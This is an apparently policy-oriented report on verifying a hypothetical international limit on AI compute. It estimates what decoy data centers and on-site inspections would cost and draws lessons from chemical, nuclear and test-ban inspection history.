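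Converting a mine into an AI data center is expensive and hard to hide. A powered mining site at Hut 8's price costs about 4% as much per megawatt as the building, land and plant of an AI data center. Most of the difference is for things that a mine lacks, such as heavier cooling, backup power and a better building. Some of that work would be visible from above, so a verifier who has cleared a mine could monitor it with ordinary photographs and return only if new cooling plant appeared. The photographs would not reveal a few AI servers in a corner of the mine.

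Ordinary cloud data centers are closer lookalikes, because they have the same halls, chillers, generators and fiber as AI data centers. They also earn money from their customers, so a state can use one as a decoy at almost no extra cost. But the two will become easier to tell apart in photographs if AI data centers need ever more cooling and ordinary ones do not. Epoch AI expects the standard Amazon Web Services building, which has no obvious external cooling, to become less viable for AI as power per square meter rises.

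An idle data center that its owner has already paid for can also serve as a decoy. In March 2025, MIT Technology Review reported that many of the AI data centers China had rushed to build stood unused. Demand for AI has grown since then, so fewer may be empty now. Any that are still empty would have the right buildings and cooling equipment, and a believable reason for being inactive.

Thermal images would show that such a hall is cold, but a partly used site is harder to judge. A 100 MW data center running at a fifth of its capacity would look underused, but it could still power two 10 MW clusters. The owner could say it lacked customers, and the verifier would have trouble disproving this from outside.

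### How many innocent candidates exist

If many innocent sites already look like AI data centers, a deceiver has less reason to build a decoy. A 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, which Koopmanschap and Barten cite, estimated that there were 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide. Pilz and Heim had only 70% confidence in that range and thought it was probably too low, because their data lacked many Chinese facilities and data centers that companies run for themselves. They also estimated that there were 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 MW, so lowering the threshold would make the list much longer.

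Epoch AI's catalog now covers 96 AI data centers with a combined 15.1 GW of IT power, an average of about 157 MW each. The largest, Amazon's in New Carlisle, Indiana, draws 1,037 MW. Epoch AI estimates that the catalog covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity as of December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence range of 30% to 79%. That is much better coverage than the 15% of chips that Koopmanschap and Barten reported.

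The coverage estimate implies that sites missing from the catalog use roughly 18 GW of IT power, with a range of 4 GW to 35 GW, if they have as much computing per megawatt as the sites in it. That would be enough for about 180 sites of 100 MW or 1,800 sites of 10 MW. Epoch AI acknowledges that many data centers below 100 MW could together hold significant capacity. Most of the missing sites are probably ordinary businesses that nobody has tried to hide.

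The effect of a decoy depends on how many innocent sites remain after screening. Suppose screening dismisses 80% of the data centers in the 2023 estimate, leaving 67 to 265 worldwide. If 20 decoys survive the same screening, they make up 7% to 23% of the remaining list. If screening dismisses 95% of the innocent sites, only 17 to 66 remain, and the same 20 decoys make up 23% to 54%. The list for any one country would be shorter, so a few decoys there could matter more. Purpose-built decoys are therefore most useful against a verifier who is already good at dismissing innocent sites, because a state facing a poor one can rely on the mines and data centers it already has.

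## What an inspection costs in money and working time

No treaty inspector has visited a suspected secret AI data center, so any estimate of what a visit would cost has to be based on other kinds of inspection. Those range from about $36,000 for an additional routine visit to a chemical plant to about $10 million for a five-week search of a desert. The cost of a data center visit would depend mostly on what is in the building. Inspectors could clear an empty shell in a day or two, but a large cryptocurrency mine might take them two weeks or more.

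### What existing inspectorates spend

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects chemical plants to check that nobody is misusing them to make weapons. For 2026, OPCW (2025) budgeted €33.2 million for verification and approved 210 of these inspections. That averages €158,000 per inspection, or $182,000 at an assumed $1.15 to the euro. The true average is lower because the budget also pays for other work, such as inspections of declared chemical weapons sites.

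One more inspection costs roughly €31,000 ($36,000), based on the preliminary budget for 2027. That budget provides €34.2 million for 241 inspections, which is €963,000 more for 31 more inspections. Price rises or savings elsewhere could account for part of the difference.

Even at that price, governments argue over the number of inspections. In *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), the Indian delegation to the OPCW pointed out that 241 inspections a year had been normal before the COVID-19 pandemic. It asked the organization to return to that number in 2027 and suggested using leftover money from 2024 if funds ran short. The extra inspections would cost little more than 1% of the organization's total budget, so an inspectorate can use up its allotted inspections even when its members could easily afford more.

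The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) allocates €171.4 million to nuclear verification for 2026. The IAEA reports that its inspectors carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field at over 1,300 locations in 2024. Dividing the 2026 budget by the 2024 count gives about €57,000 ($66,000) per activity, or €73,000 ($84,000) with a proportionate share of the agency's administration.

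Dividing the budget by the days inspectors spend in the field gives a more useful figure for pricing a longer visit. Nuclear Engineering International reported that inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, so each day an inspector spends there costs about €12,200 ($14,000), including a share of all other costs in the budget. An average activity takes just under five of these days. The calculation uses a 2026 budget and work from earlier years, but the agency's budget has been nearly flat, so this probably makes little difference.

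| Type of inspection | Annual budget or total cost | Number | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical industry, 2026 | $38 million | 210 | $182,000 |
| Chemical industry, 2027 | $39 million | 241 | $163,000 |
| Nuclear verification | $197 million | About 3,000 | $66,000 |
| Nuclear test-ban exercise, 2014 | About $10 million | 1 | About $10 million |

The exercise in the last row took place in Jordan. The treaty banning all nuclear tests is not in force, so its organization, the CTBTO, can only practice inspections. Kimball's *CTBTO Conducts Major Field Exercise* (2014) puts the cost of the five-week exercise at $10.3 million, including equipment and services that governments donated, and CTBTO's *High-level group observes IFE14's field activities* gives a total of about $10 million. However, CTBTO's *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise begins in Jordan* (2014) values the donations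 alone at $10 million, so the full cost may have been higher.

A test-ban inspection is a much larger task than searching one building. Up to 40 inspectors look for evidence of an explosion across 1,000 square kilometers, according to Labak, Chiappini and colleagues (2016). The exercise in Jordan took four years to prepare and used 150 tonnes of equipment. Inspectors at a suspect data center would know which building to search, so $10 million is a reasonable upper limit for a visit.

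Export-control checks cost far less. Under the US State Department's Blue Lantern program, which Wasil and colleagues suggest as a model for tracking AI chips, officials check buyers of American defense equipment before approving a license, before shipment and after delivery. If one officer and a local assistant each spend five days on a check, at $1,000 a day each, it costs about $10,000. Officials use such a check to settle a narrow question, such as whether the goods are where the buyer said they would be. The replicas in the Supermicro case suggest that they may get even that wrong if the check is quick.

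### Why one more visit costs less than the average

Most of an inspectorate's spending does not depend on how many visits it makes. The IAEA's verification budget covers laboratories, instruments, computer systems, training, satellite image analysis and the evaluation of each state's reports. If inspectors made one fewer visit, the agency would save the plane tickets and some laboratory work but would still need the laboratory.

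The average cost of a visit therefore depends heavily on the number of visits. Suppose an AI inspectorate had the OPCW's verification budget but made only 20 visits a year, the most a country would have to accept under the draft by Scher and colleagues. Each visit would cost an average of $1.9 million, or $9.9 million with the IAEA's verification budget. In either case, a twenty-first visit might cost only about $100,000 if inspectors were free to make it.

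If the inspectors needed for a visit were not available, the inspectorate would have to hire more people or cancel another visit. Inspecting at short notice also requires spare staff. A team of ten on permanent standby, at $220,000 per person per year, would cost $2.2 million a year, or $110,000 per visit at 20 visits a year.

How much a decoy adds to inspection costs depends on how long the deception lasts. A single unexpected decoy adds only the cost of one extra visit. If decoys appear every year, the inspectorate needs more inspectors, analysts and equipment, and the cost of each extra visit rises toward the average cost of a visit.

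Both figures leave out much of the cost of finding a suspect site. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, examined four countries where the IAEA investigated what proved to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In three of them (Syria, North Korea and Iran), the investigation began mainly or entirely because of tips from national intelligence agencies. The IAEA's budget does not include the cost of those agencies' satellites and informants. However, governments would pay for most of these even without an AI treaty, so only the extra work on suspected data centers should count toward the cost of an inspection.

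Visits prompted by suspicion are also a small part of the IAEA's work. An agreement called the Additional Protocol gives inspectors wider access to a country, including to places where it has not declared nuclear material. They used this access 183 times in 2018, or in 6% of that year's 3,011 field verifications, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. The rest were mostly planned work at known facilities. An average based on those visits probably understates the cost of searching an unfamiliar building whose owner may be hiding something.

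### What inspectors would do at a suspect site

Baker describes how inspectors could check AI chips using methods from nuclear arms control. His steps are mostly for declared data centers, but many would also work at a suspect one. A visit could proceed in this order:

1. **Watch the exits.** Inspectors check anything that leaves the building or a room they have not yet searched, so the host cannot move chips ahead of them.
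2. **Check the power and cooling.** They measure the current at the substation and at the main cables into each hall, then compare it with the heat leaving the building. This takes a few hours.
3. **Enter the halls.** They count the racks and note any that look different or have unusually thick network cables.
4. **Sample the servers.** They choose machines at random, open them and compare the serial numbers with the chip registry, if there is one.
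5. **Test the chips.** They switch on the sampled servers to confirm that the chips are real and working.
6. **Look for hidden rooms.** They compare the building's measurements with its plans and follow power cables and cooling pipes to where they end.
7. **Interview the staff.** Baker and colleagues suggest that inconsistencies between interviews could reveal a violation, although the method fails if the people involved lie well.

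Interviewing everyone at a 10 MW site would take three to five working days, assuming 20 to 35 employees and an hour for each. A second pair of inspectors could do this while the others searched the halls.

Testing servers takes longer when the agreement forbids smaller clusters. Baker gives a formula for the number of chips to examine over a year, which for a single visit becomes:

Number to test = log(1 − *p*) ÷ log(1 − *M*/*N*)

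Here *p* is the chance of finding at least one forbidden item, *M* is the number of forbidden items and *N* is the total number of items. The formula also works for whole servers. The table applies it to a 10 MW hall with 1,250 servers, most of them replicas, and a 95% chance of finding a real one. It assumes four pairs of inspectors, with each pair able to open and test 30 servers a day.

| Smallest cluster that matters | Real servers among 1,250 | Servers to test | Time for four pairs |
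|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 125 | 29 | 2 hours |
| 100 H100s | 12 or 13 | About 300 | 2.5 days |
| More than 16 H100s | 3 | About 790 | 6–7 days |

The last row uses an exact calculation because Baker's formula lets inspectors pick the same item twice, which overstates the sample size when samples are large. The three sizes are close to those at which *Keep the Future Human*, *A Narrow Path* and the draft by Scher and colleagues would begin supervision. A strict agreement therefore means more inspections and slower ones.

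Replicas draw no power, so inspectors could quickly find the few real servers, if they were running, with a thermal camera or a meter on each rack's power supply. Random tests would mainly guard against the host switching off real servers for the visit.

### How long each kind of site would take

An empty shell would be the quickest to inspect. A cluster cannot run without power and cooling, so inspectors who find dead transformers and hollow cooling units would have little left to do beyond searching for hidden rooms and a second power supply. The floor of a 10 MW shell might cover 2,000 to 10,000 square meters, which six people could search in a day or two.

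Dummy racks would add a few days to an inspection, because finding one replica would not prove that the whole hall was fake. Inspectors would have to keep looking until they had ruled out a forbidden cluster among the replicas.

A working lookalike is slow to inspect because its power, heat and staff are real. In a cryptocurrency mine, inspectors would have to show that none of the power went to AI. A 10-megawatt mine has about 3,000 machines if each draws 3.3 kilowatts. Three eight-chip AI servers would together use about 30 kilowatts, or 0.3% of the mine's power, which is too little to stand out on the main meter. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, inspectors would have to test about 1,900 randomly chosen machines. That would take four pairs of inspectors 16 days.

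Looking at every machine would be faster because AI servers and mining machines look different. At ten seconds per machine, one pair of inspectors could check all 3,000 in about a day. At a mine with 100,000 machines, four pairs would need about nine days. They would also have to open a sample of the machines, in case someone had put AI chips inside mining machine casings.

| What is in the building | 10 MW site | 100 MW site |
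|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1–2 days | 2–3 days |
| Dummy racks | 2–7 days | 4–14 days |
| A working lookalike | 4–10 days | 7–20 days |

These durations are estimates, and the longer ones are for stricter agreements. Nuclear inspections suggest that they are realistic. According to an IAEA publication cited by Baker, a full check of the material at a large facility can take up to ten inspectors 7 to 14 days. That is up to 140 inspector-days at a site the inspectors already know and whose contents the owner has declared.

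The host also loses money if a search interrupts its business. At the average income estimated earlier, a 10 MW mine would lose about $17,000 in income for each day of complete shutdown but save about $14,000 in electricity. An ordinary cloud data center would lose much more, and its customers might leave, so inspectors would probably have to search it one room at a time. That would make the visit longer and give the host more chances to move equipment.

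### Adding up the price of a visit

The next table shows the cost of three visits of different lengths. The short visit is enough for an empty shell, the medium one could cover a hall of dummy racks or a small working lookalike, and the long one is for a large lookalike under a strict agreement. Staff time includes preparation, travel and writing the report. All prices are assumptions, including the $1,000 per person per day for staff time.

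| | Short visit | Medium visit | Long visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | 6 | 10 | 20 |
| Days on site | 2 | 5 | 14 |
| Total working days | 60 | 150 | 600 |
| Staff time | $60,000 | $150,000 | $600,000 |
| Travel and lodging | $30,000 | $60,000 | $180,000 |
| Equipment and freight | $20,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Analysis afterward | $10,000 | $50,000 | $300,000 |
| Direct cost | $120,000 | $360,000 | $1.4 million |
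| Cost with a share of the standing organization | $340,000 | $980,000 | $4.5 million |

The last row uses the IAEA calculation's rate of $14,000 for each inspector's day in the field and allows two days for travel. The total is about three times the direct cost. The rate may be too high for an AI inspectorate, which would not need laboratories to analyze uranium and plutonium. But it may be too low for a small new inspectorate, because the IAEA spreads its fixed costs over thousands of visits a year.

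Even the short visit costs more than three times as much as an additional chemical inspection. A routine visit to a chemical plant needs fewer people, and inspectors can plan it well in advance.

Working time could be a tighter limit than money. Twenty medium visits a year would take 3,000 working days, or about 14 full-time inspectors, while twenty long visits would take 12,000 days, or about 55 inspectors. An inspectorate that had planned for empty buildings could not quickly find 40 more people who can test AI servers. A state that offered working lookalikes could therefore use up its inspectors' time without increasing the number of visits.

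### Cheaper checks before a visit

The IAEA does much of its work on undeclared nuclear sites at its headquarters. *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (IAEA, 2025) explains that the agency combines analysis there with field visits. For each country, analysts estimate how long it would take to produce enough material for a weapon by each possible route, and the agency concentrates on the shortest and most sensitive routes. A verifier of an AI agreement could similarly start with the suspect sites that could break the agreement's limit soonest.

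The obvious first check is a new commercial satellite image, which costs roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. If we assume a minimum order of 25 square kilometers and a top price of $300 per square kilometer, one image costs about $400 to $7,500. The table also includes analysts' time at $1,000 a day and thermal images at an assumed $2,000 to $10,000 each.

| Check | Cost per site | Likely time |
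|---|---|---|
| New daylight image | $2,000–13,000 | Days |
| Thermal image | $3,000–13,000 | Days |
| Request for clarification | $5,000–20,000 | 2–8 weeks |
| Utility, customs and purchase records | $10,000–30,000 | 1–4 months |
| All four | $20,000–76,000 | Up to 4 months if done together |

A request for clarification asks the host to explain the site and supply evidence, such as a lease or an electricity bill. It takes little of the verifier's money or working time because the host does most of the work. Banks could also do some of it if they were required to flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware, as Wasil and colleagues suggest. American banks already flag transactions that might be money laundering. But a host that wants an inspection can give vague answers. A host that is hiding a real cluster can use the weeks of correspondence to finish a training run.

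Screening saves money if:

Chance that screening dismisses the site × cost of a visit > cost of screening

If a visit costs $980,000, all four checks together are worth doing when they have more than a 2% to 8% chance of making it unnecessary. For a short visit at its direct cost of $120,000, that chance must be more than 17% to 63%. A verifier with spare inspectors might therefore skip the slower checks and visit a building that is probably empty. If inspection slots are scarce, screening is worth more than this because avoiding a visit also frees a slot for another site.

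Repeated thermal images of a site can cost as much as an inspection. Under a strict agreement, daily images of a cold site with room for 10,000 H100e would cost $0.7 million to $3.7 million a year. A site with room for ten times as many would need more frequent images, which would cost $7 million to $35 million a year. A state with its own thermal satellites would pay less per image, and a commercial customer would probably get a discount, but inspecting a cold site could still be cheaper than monitoring it by satellite for a year.

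Searching without a lead costs even more. At $15 per square kilometer, imaging all of China once would cost about $144 million. A verifier would more likely use free, coarse images for most of the country and buy sharp ones only for places that looked suspicious.

### Low, middle and high estimates

The cost of an inspection can vary a hundredfold, depending on the building, the agreement's limits and how much of the standing organization's expenses the visit has to cover.

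| Estimate | Cost per inspection | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $0.1 million | Inspectors with time to spare make a short visit to an empty shell |
| Middle | $1 million | A medium visit also pays its share of the standing organization |
| High | $10 million | An inspectorate as large as the IAEA's makes only 20 visits a year, or a search is as large as the exercise in Jordan |

The middle figure is the most realistic for a 10 MW site. A long visit to a large working mine would cost about $4.5 million, between the middle and high estimates. Full screening would add at most $76,000 per site, which would raise the low estimate substantially but hardly change the other two.

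## What an inspection costs in diplomacy and secrets

Besides paying for flights and inspectors, a government that demands entry to a foreign site makes an accusation that may prove false, reveals something about how it came to suspect the site, and often gives the host something in return for access. If the site is genuine, its owner may lose secrets and working time. In 1999, American inspectors visited a suspect site in North Korea and found it empty. What the United States gave up diplomatically probably mattered much more than the expense of the trip.

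### The empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri

In 1998, US officials suspected that North Korea was hiding part of a nuclear weapons program in a huge underground complex near the village of Kumchang-ri. Under the 1994 Agreed Framework, North Korea had frozen its known program, and an international consortium was to supply it with fuel oil and two power reactors. A secret nuclear site would have broken that agreement. North Korean officials at first insisted that the complex was for storing food, according to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*.

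The United States and North Korea held talks about the site in December 1998, and on March 16, 1999, they agreed on a visit. During the talks, North Korea reportedly asked for $300 million and a million tons of food, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection*. The United States refused to pay for access but agreed to start a pilot project to improve North Korea's potato production. It also continued to give food aid, which it described as humanitarian.

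Fourteen Americans inspected the site from May 20 to the evening of May 22. According to the State Department's account in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), they could measure and film every underground area and photograph agreed buildings on the surface. They spent two days crisscrossing the tunnels, almost all of which were still bare rock, and found no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment there. The State Department (2000) announced that a second team returned in May 2000 and found the complex unchanged, unfinished and empty.

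The price of this access depends on how much of the food aid counts as payment. The United States promised 600,000 tons in 1999, which NTI values at about $300 million. The trip itself was similar in size to the medium visit priced earlier, which has a direct cost of $360,000. If all the food was payment, access cost more than 800 times as much as the trip. But the United States had given 500,000 tons the year before without any inspection. The extra 100,000 tons was worth about $50 million at NTI's price, and North Korea might have received it anyway because of its famine.

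The accusation also endangered the 1994 deal. After the suspicions arose and North Korea fired a medium-range missile over Japan in August 1998, members of Congress threatened to stop paying for the fuel oil. Congress eventually provided $35 million, on condition that the president certify that North Korea had no nuclear activities outside the deal. The visit found the tunnels empty, which helped the administration meet Congress's conditions.

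The inspection did not convince everyone. The inspectors entered 65 days after the agreement, and skeptics said satellites had shown more vehicles and people at the site before the visit, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang*. They suspected that North Korea had moved equipment out. The State Department's spokesman said construction had not reached the stage at which he would expect to see nuclear equipment. Other critics argued that North Korea could still convert the tunnels later. Inspectors at a half-built data center would face the same two doubts, because the chips might already have been removed or might not have arrived yet. They might have to come back, as the Americans did in 2000, so one unfinished building could use up several visits.

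None of these accounts suggests that Kumchang-ri was a deliberate decoy. North Korea may have dug the tunnels for some other military purpose and then realized how much the United States wanted to see them. A state can bargain over a suspicious site just as well even if it didn't build the site to deceive.

Such bargaining would be too slow for an AI agreement. About five months passed between the December talks and the visit, and 100,000 H100e could complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in about four months. The 24-hour deadline that Scher and colleagues propose would solve this problem, but only if the host obeyed it.

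### Why states avoid making accusations

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have had the right to request challenge inspections since 1997. None had done so by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The OPCW still trains inspectors for these visits, but 51 of the 193 members have not told it where a team could enter their country.

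FDD's *Countering Iran's Covert Chemical Weapons Program* (2026), a memo from a Washington think tank, gives two reasons why members have held back from requesting challenge inspections. They fear that the accused state would refuse, or would retaliate by demanding inspections of its accuser. The United States has reported since 2011 that it can't certify Iran's compliance with the treaty, but it has never requested a challenge inspection there. Israel signed the treaty but has not ratified it, partly because it fears that other members could ask to inspect its nuclear sites.

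The OPCW's less gloomy explanation is that the treaty's drafters had a different political environment in mind, and that members have asked for other kinds of missions instead, in countries such as Syria, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Many of those missions investigated the use of toxic chemicals, which leaves victims and samples. Ukraine's government wanted the investigation there and invited the experts onto its own territory. A verifier looking for a secret data center would have no such alternative, because the evidence would be inside the accused state.

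Retaliatory inspections would favor the owner of a decoy. Suppose a state demands to inspect a rival's suspect site and finds an empty shell. The rival, having given away nothing, then demands to inspect one of the accuser's working AI data centers, and the accuser has to open one of its most valuable facilities.

Requesting an inspection also gives away intelligence. Under the chemical treaty, the accuser must name the state, describe the size and type of the site, and specify its concern, according to the text that FAS reproduces. Citing a commercial satellite image reveals little about the accuser's methods, but citing a private purchase record could lead the host to an informant. A decoy adds to this risk because its owner knows which signatures are fake, so even a vague request may show which of them the other side noticed. A verifier could reduce the risk by citing only commercial images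 and also visiting some randomly chosen sites.

Inspections cause less offense when they are routine. Baker points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) that the political bar to inspecting a suspect nuclear site is much lower under the IAEA's Additional Protocol, and that such inspections are much more frequent. The IAEA used its wider access 183 times in 2018, so it can present each visit as ordinary work. A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, requires a government to make an accusation in its own name.

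### How the test-ban talks arrived at three and seven

Governments also bargain over how many inspections to allow. In the test-ban talks of the early 1960s, Khrushchev often said that three a year were enough and that more would amount to spying, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, part of its official history. In 1962, the American negotiator Arthur Dean discussed the number informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. The Soviet side came away believing that Washington would accept two to four inspections a year, but Dean said he had suggested eight to ten. On December 19, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy to accept what he believed was the American offer, and Kennedy corrected him.

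The United States still lowered the number of inspections it asked for, to ten and then to seven by March 1963, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*. In April, the American and British ambassadors reportedly proposed 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year, according to the newspaper report *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*. In July, Khrushchev withdrew his own offer and said he would permit none.

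Technical progress may explain part of the American retreat. The Harvard Crimson argued that better earthquake detection had made Washington's insistence on inspections look unwarranted. But better detection can't explain why the Soviet offer fell from three to zero, since it should have made a few visits more useful. The two sides also discussed the technical questions at length. They held ten meetings in January 1963, at which the Soviet delegation handed over a list of 73 seismic stations, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, but the meetings ended without agreement.

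The 20 visits a year in the draft by Scher and colleagues could shrink in the same way once governments began bargaining. A quota of three or seven would be much easier to exhaust with decoys. Setting a total for several years might help, because inspectors could save visits in a quiet year and use them when many suspect sites appeared at once.

### What the host of a real facility could lose

Khrushchev's complaint about spying is an example of a more general problem. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that access which reassures one state can expose the weaknesses of the other. In their model, one state might secretly build weapons while another monitors it. An agreement between them has to meet two requirements:

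1. Monitoring must make cheating risky enough that the first state prefers to comply.
2. Monitoring must not reveal so much that the second state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

If we leave out the discount for future gains, the first requirement is:

Chance that cheating ends the agreement × value of the agreement ≥ expected gain from cheating − cost of trying

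Chance that cheating ends the agreement = *λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)

Here *λ* is the chance that the cheating state finishes the weapon in a given period, in which case the other state finds out. *τ* is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded. If *λ* is 10% and *τ* is 50%, cheating ends the agreement 55% of the time. More access raises *τ*, but it also reveals more secrets. If meeting the first requirement takes more access than the second allows, the two states can't reach an agreement. The model leaves out the cost of paying inspectors, which Coe and Vaynman consider negligible compared with the costs of arming and conflict.

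Coe and Vaynman's clearest example is Iraq. It had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it still obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of his Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding the weapons programs and keeping Saddam alive. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took his resistance as evidence that he was hiding weapons. According to Coe and Vaynman, the failure to settle whether he was hiding them contributed to the war in 2003.

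A host may also want to hide how little it has. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown that its stocks of war material were dangerously low. A government that has boasted about its AI industry might keep inspectors out of an idle data center for the same reason.

Daley applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to AI. The same cluster may run commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programs. To check whether a training run had exceeded a limit, inspectors might ask how many chips the cluster has, how they are connected and how heavily the owner uses them. The answers could also reveal how quickly the country can mobilize its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and how a leading laboratory organizes its work. The host also has to consider what a rival with better tools could later learn from the same data.

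Interrupted work is a smaller loss, but it is easier to estimate in dollars. If computing equipment lasts five years and buildings last 15, a real AI data center depreciates by about $160,000 a day at 10 MW and $1.6 million a day at 100 MW. Each day of complete shutdown wastes that amount. The table compares the losses at three kinds of 10 MW site.

| Site | Secrets at risk | Cost of a five-day shutdown |
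|---|---|---|
| Empty shell | Almost none | Nothing |
| Cryptocurrency mine | Few | About $15,000 |
| Lawful AI data center | Chip numbers, network design, training methods, possibly military work | About $0.8 million |

The mine's figure is its lost income minus what it saves on electricity. Shutting down the AI data center would cost its owner more than twice what a medium visit would directly cost the inspectors. At 100 MW, the owner would lose about $8 million, although inspectors could avoid much of that loss by searching one hall at a time.

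### Why an empty site changes the bargain

The owner of an empty decoy loses almost nothing by admitting inspectors, because there are no secrets inside and no work to interrupt. The owner can also pretend to be reluctant and ask for something in return. An honest host with valuable secrets might make the same demands, so the inspecting side can't tell from the bargaining alone whether the site is a decoy.

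The owner can also refuse an inspection, which could keep the accusation in the news for months while the accuser decides whether to reveal more of its evidence or drop the matter. Refusal would not prove that the site was real, since Iraq resisted inspections even when it had no forbidden weapons left.

But refusing an inspection is dangerous for the deceiver. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a host that kept inspectors out after the deadline would break the agreement, even if the building was empty. A nuclear power might not fear being invaded as Iraq was, but its rivals could impose sanctions or abandon the limits on their own AI projects. A deceiver who wanted the agreement to survive would probably let the inspectors in before its rivals took those steps.

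### Managed access in practice

Managed access can protect many of the host's secrets. It made possible the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their land-based intermediate-range missiles. Coe and Vaynman recount that the United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar.

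In the second round of talks, between 1985 and 1987, the United States asked for access to only one missile factory. It also devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted ones. American officials knew that the Soviet Union could hide some violations under these rules, but they accepted the risk because the procedures would still reveal enough and would expose far fewer secrets.

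Something similar may be possible with computers. Lawfare describes techniques that let a host run an agreed program on its private data and prove that the result is correct without revealing the data. Daley wants the host to be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, a property he calls "filterability". He cites recent work that reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that the approach would work for a whole agreement against a hostile state.

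These techniques suit declared data centers better than suspect ones. They can confirm what a known set of chips computed, which doesn't show whether a locked room has chips in it. To establish that, inspectors have to measure the power and heat, then go inside if they still have doubts. They could do most of this at an empty shell without seeing anything sensitive, but at a lawful AI data center the power and heat would be real, so they would have to examine the computing itself. Managed access therefore makes a cheap decoy easier to dismiss but leaves some risk for the owner of a genuine facility.

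A deceptive host could also abuse the rules by claiming that every room contains secrets. An agreement could limit this by setting a deadline for resolving such claims and requiring the host to offer another way to answer the inspectors' question.

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspectorate could help by reporting only whether a state has complied. But both sides would have to trust it, and the CIA's infiltration of the inspections in Iraq gives future hosts reason to be suspicious.

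### How much doubt to accept

Coe and Vaynman assume in their model that monitoring never produces a false alarm. They say a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results much, but a higher one would make an agreement harder to sustain, because a state might be punished even though it had complied. A decoy is a deliberate false alarm, so if decoys became common, even states that kept the rules would be less confident that compliance would protect them.

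Daley describes a cycle in which doubt can lead to more doubt. A host restricts access because it fears spying, which leaves rival countries less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in those countries use the uncertainty to demand stricter inspections, and the host becomes more worried about spying. A few unresolved decoys could start this cycle without using up many inspections.

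Governments can resist planning for the worst case by accepting that some doubt will remain. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026), who both have experience in nuclear weapons policy, warn the designers of AI verification against worst-case planning. They argue that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political rather than technical. They also recognize that governments find it harder to ignore the worst case when a technology could do more harm.

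Their warning applies to decoys. A verifier who assumes that every unexplained building is full of AI chips will want to inspect every decoy, which a deceiver can exploit. The verifier can instead estimate how likely each site is to be real and skip the least likely ones. This is harder under a strict agreement, because a single missed site could break the limit very quickly.

### Whether a ban on concealment would cover decoys

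The limits on deception in past arms control treaties mainly covered concealment. In SALT I, their 1972 agreement on strategic missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to use "deliberate concealment measures" that impeded verification by national technical means. The INF Treaty and New START contained similar promises. Under these treaties, as under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the owner of a decoy could argue that nothing had been concealed.

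SALT II, which the two countries signed in 1979 but never brought into force, had a broader definition that covered measures a state took deliberately to hinder verification by national technical means. A decoy could fall under that definition if it made a real secret site harder to find. If the owner had no secret site, it could argue that satellites had a clear view of everything and the decoy hindered nothing.

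If a new treaty explicitly banned decoys, inspectors who found hollow cooling units on an empty building would have strong evidence of a violation, because hollow units have almost no innocent use. The ban would be much harder to enforce against a working cryptocurrency mine used as a decoy. Its owner could say it was there to make money, and the inspecting side would need documents or an informant to prove otherwise.

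## When the cost balance favors the deceiver

A state with a secret data center builds decoys so that inspectors miss the real site. If the agreement limits the number of visits, an expensive decoy can be worth building for that purpose, even though the inspecting side usually spends less. A decoy that a state has to build almost always costs more than the visit it causes, often more than ten times as much.

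### The exchange ratio for each kind of decoy

The table shows the net cost of each decoy over two years divided by the middle estimate of $1 million per inspection. Each decoy is assumed to trigger one inspection.

| Kind of decoy | Ratio at 10 MW | Ratio at 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Paperwork and cleared land | 1–2 | 6–15 |
| Empty shell with visible plant | 10–31 | 100–300 |
| Powered and staffed shell | 34–68 | 320–600 |
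| New cryptocurrency mine | 5–14 | 46–101 |
| Existing lookalike | Near 0 | Near 0 |

The ratio for cleared land overstates the deceiver's advantage, because inspectors would usually rule out the site from a second photograph before anyone traveled to it. If only one cleared site in ten led to a visit, the ratio at 10 MW would be 10 to 20.

Matching each decoy to the visit it would need doesn't change the result much. An empty 10 MW shell needs only a short visit, which costs $340,000 including a share of the standing organization's costs, so its ratio of decoy cost to inspection cost rises to between 29 and 91. A new 100 MW mine might need a long visit at $4.5 million, which lowers its ratio to between 10 and 22.

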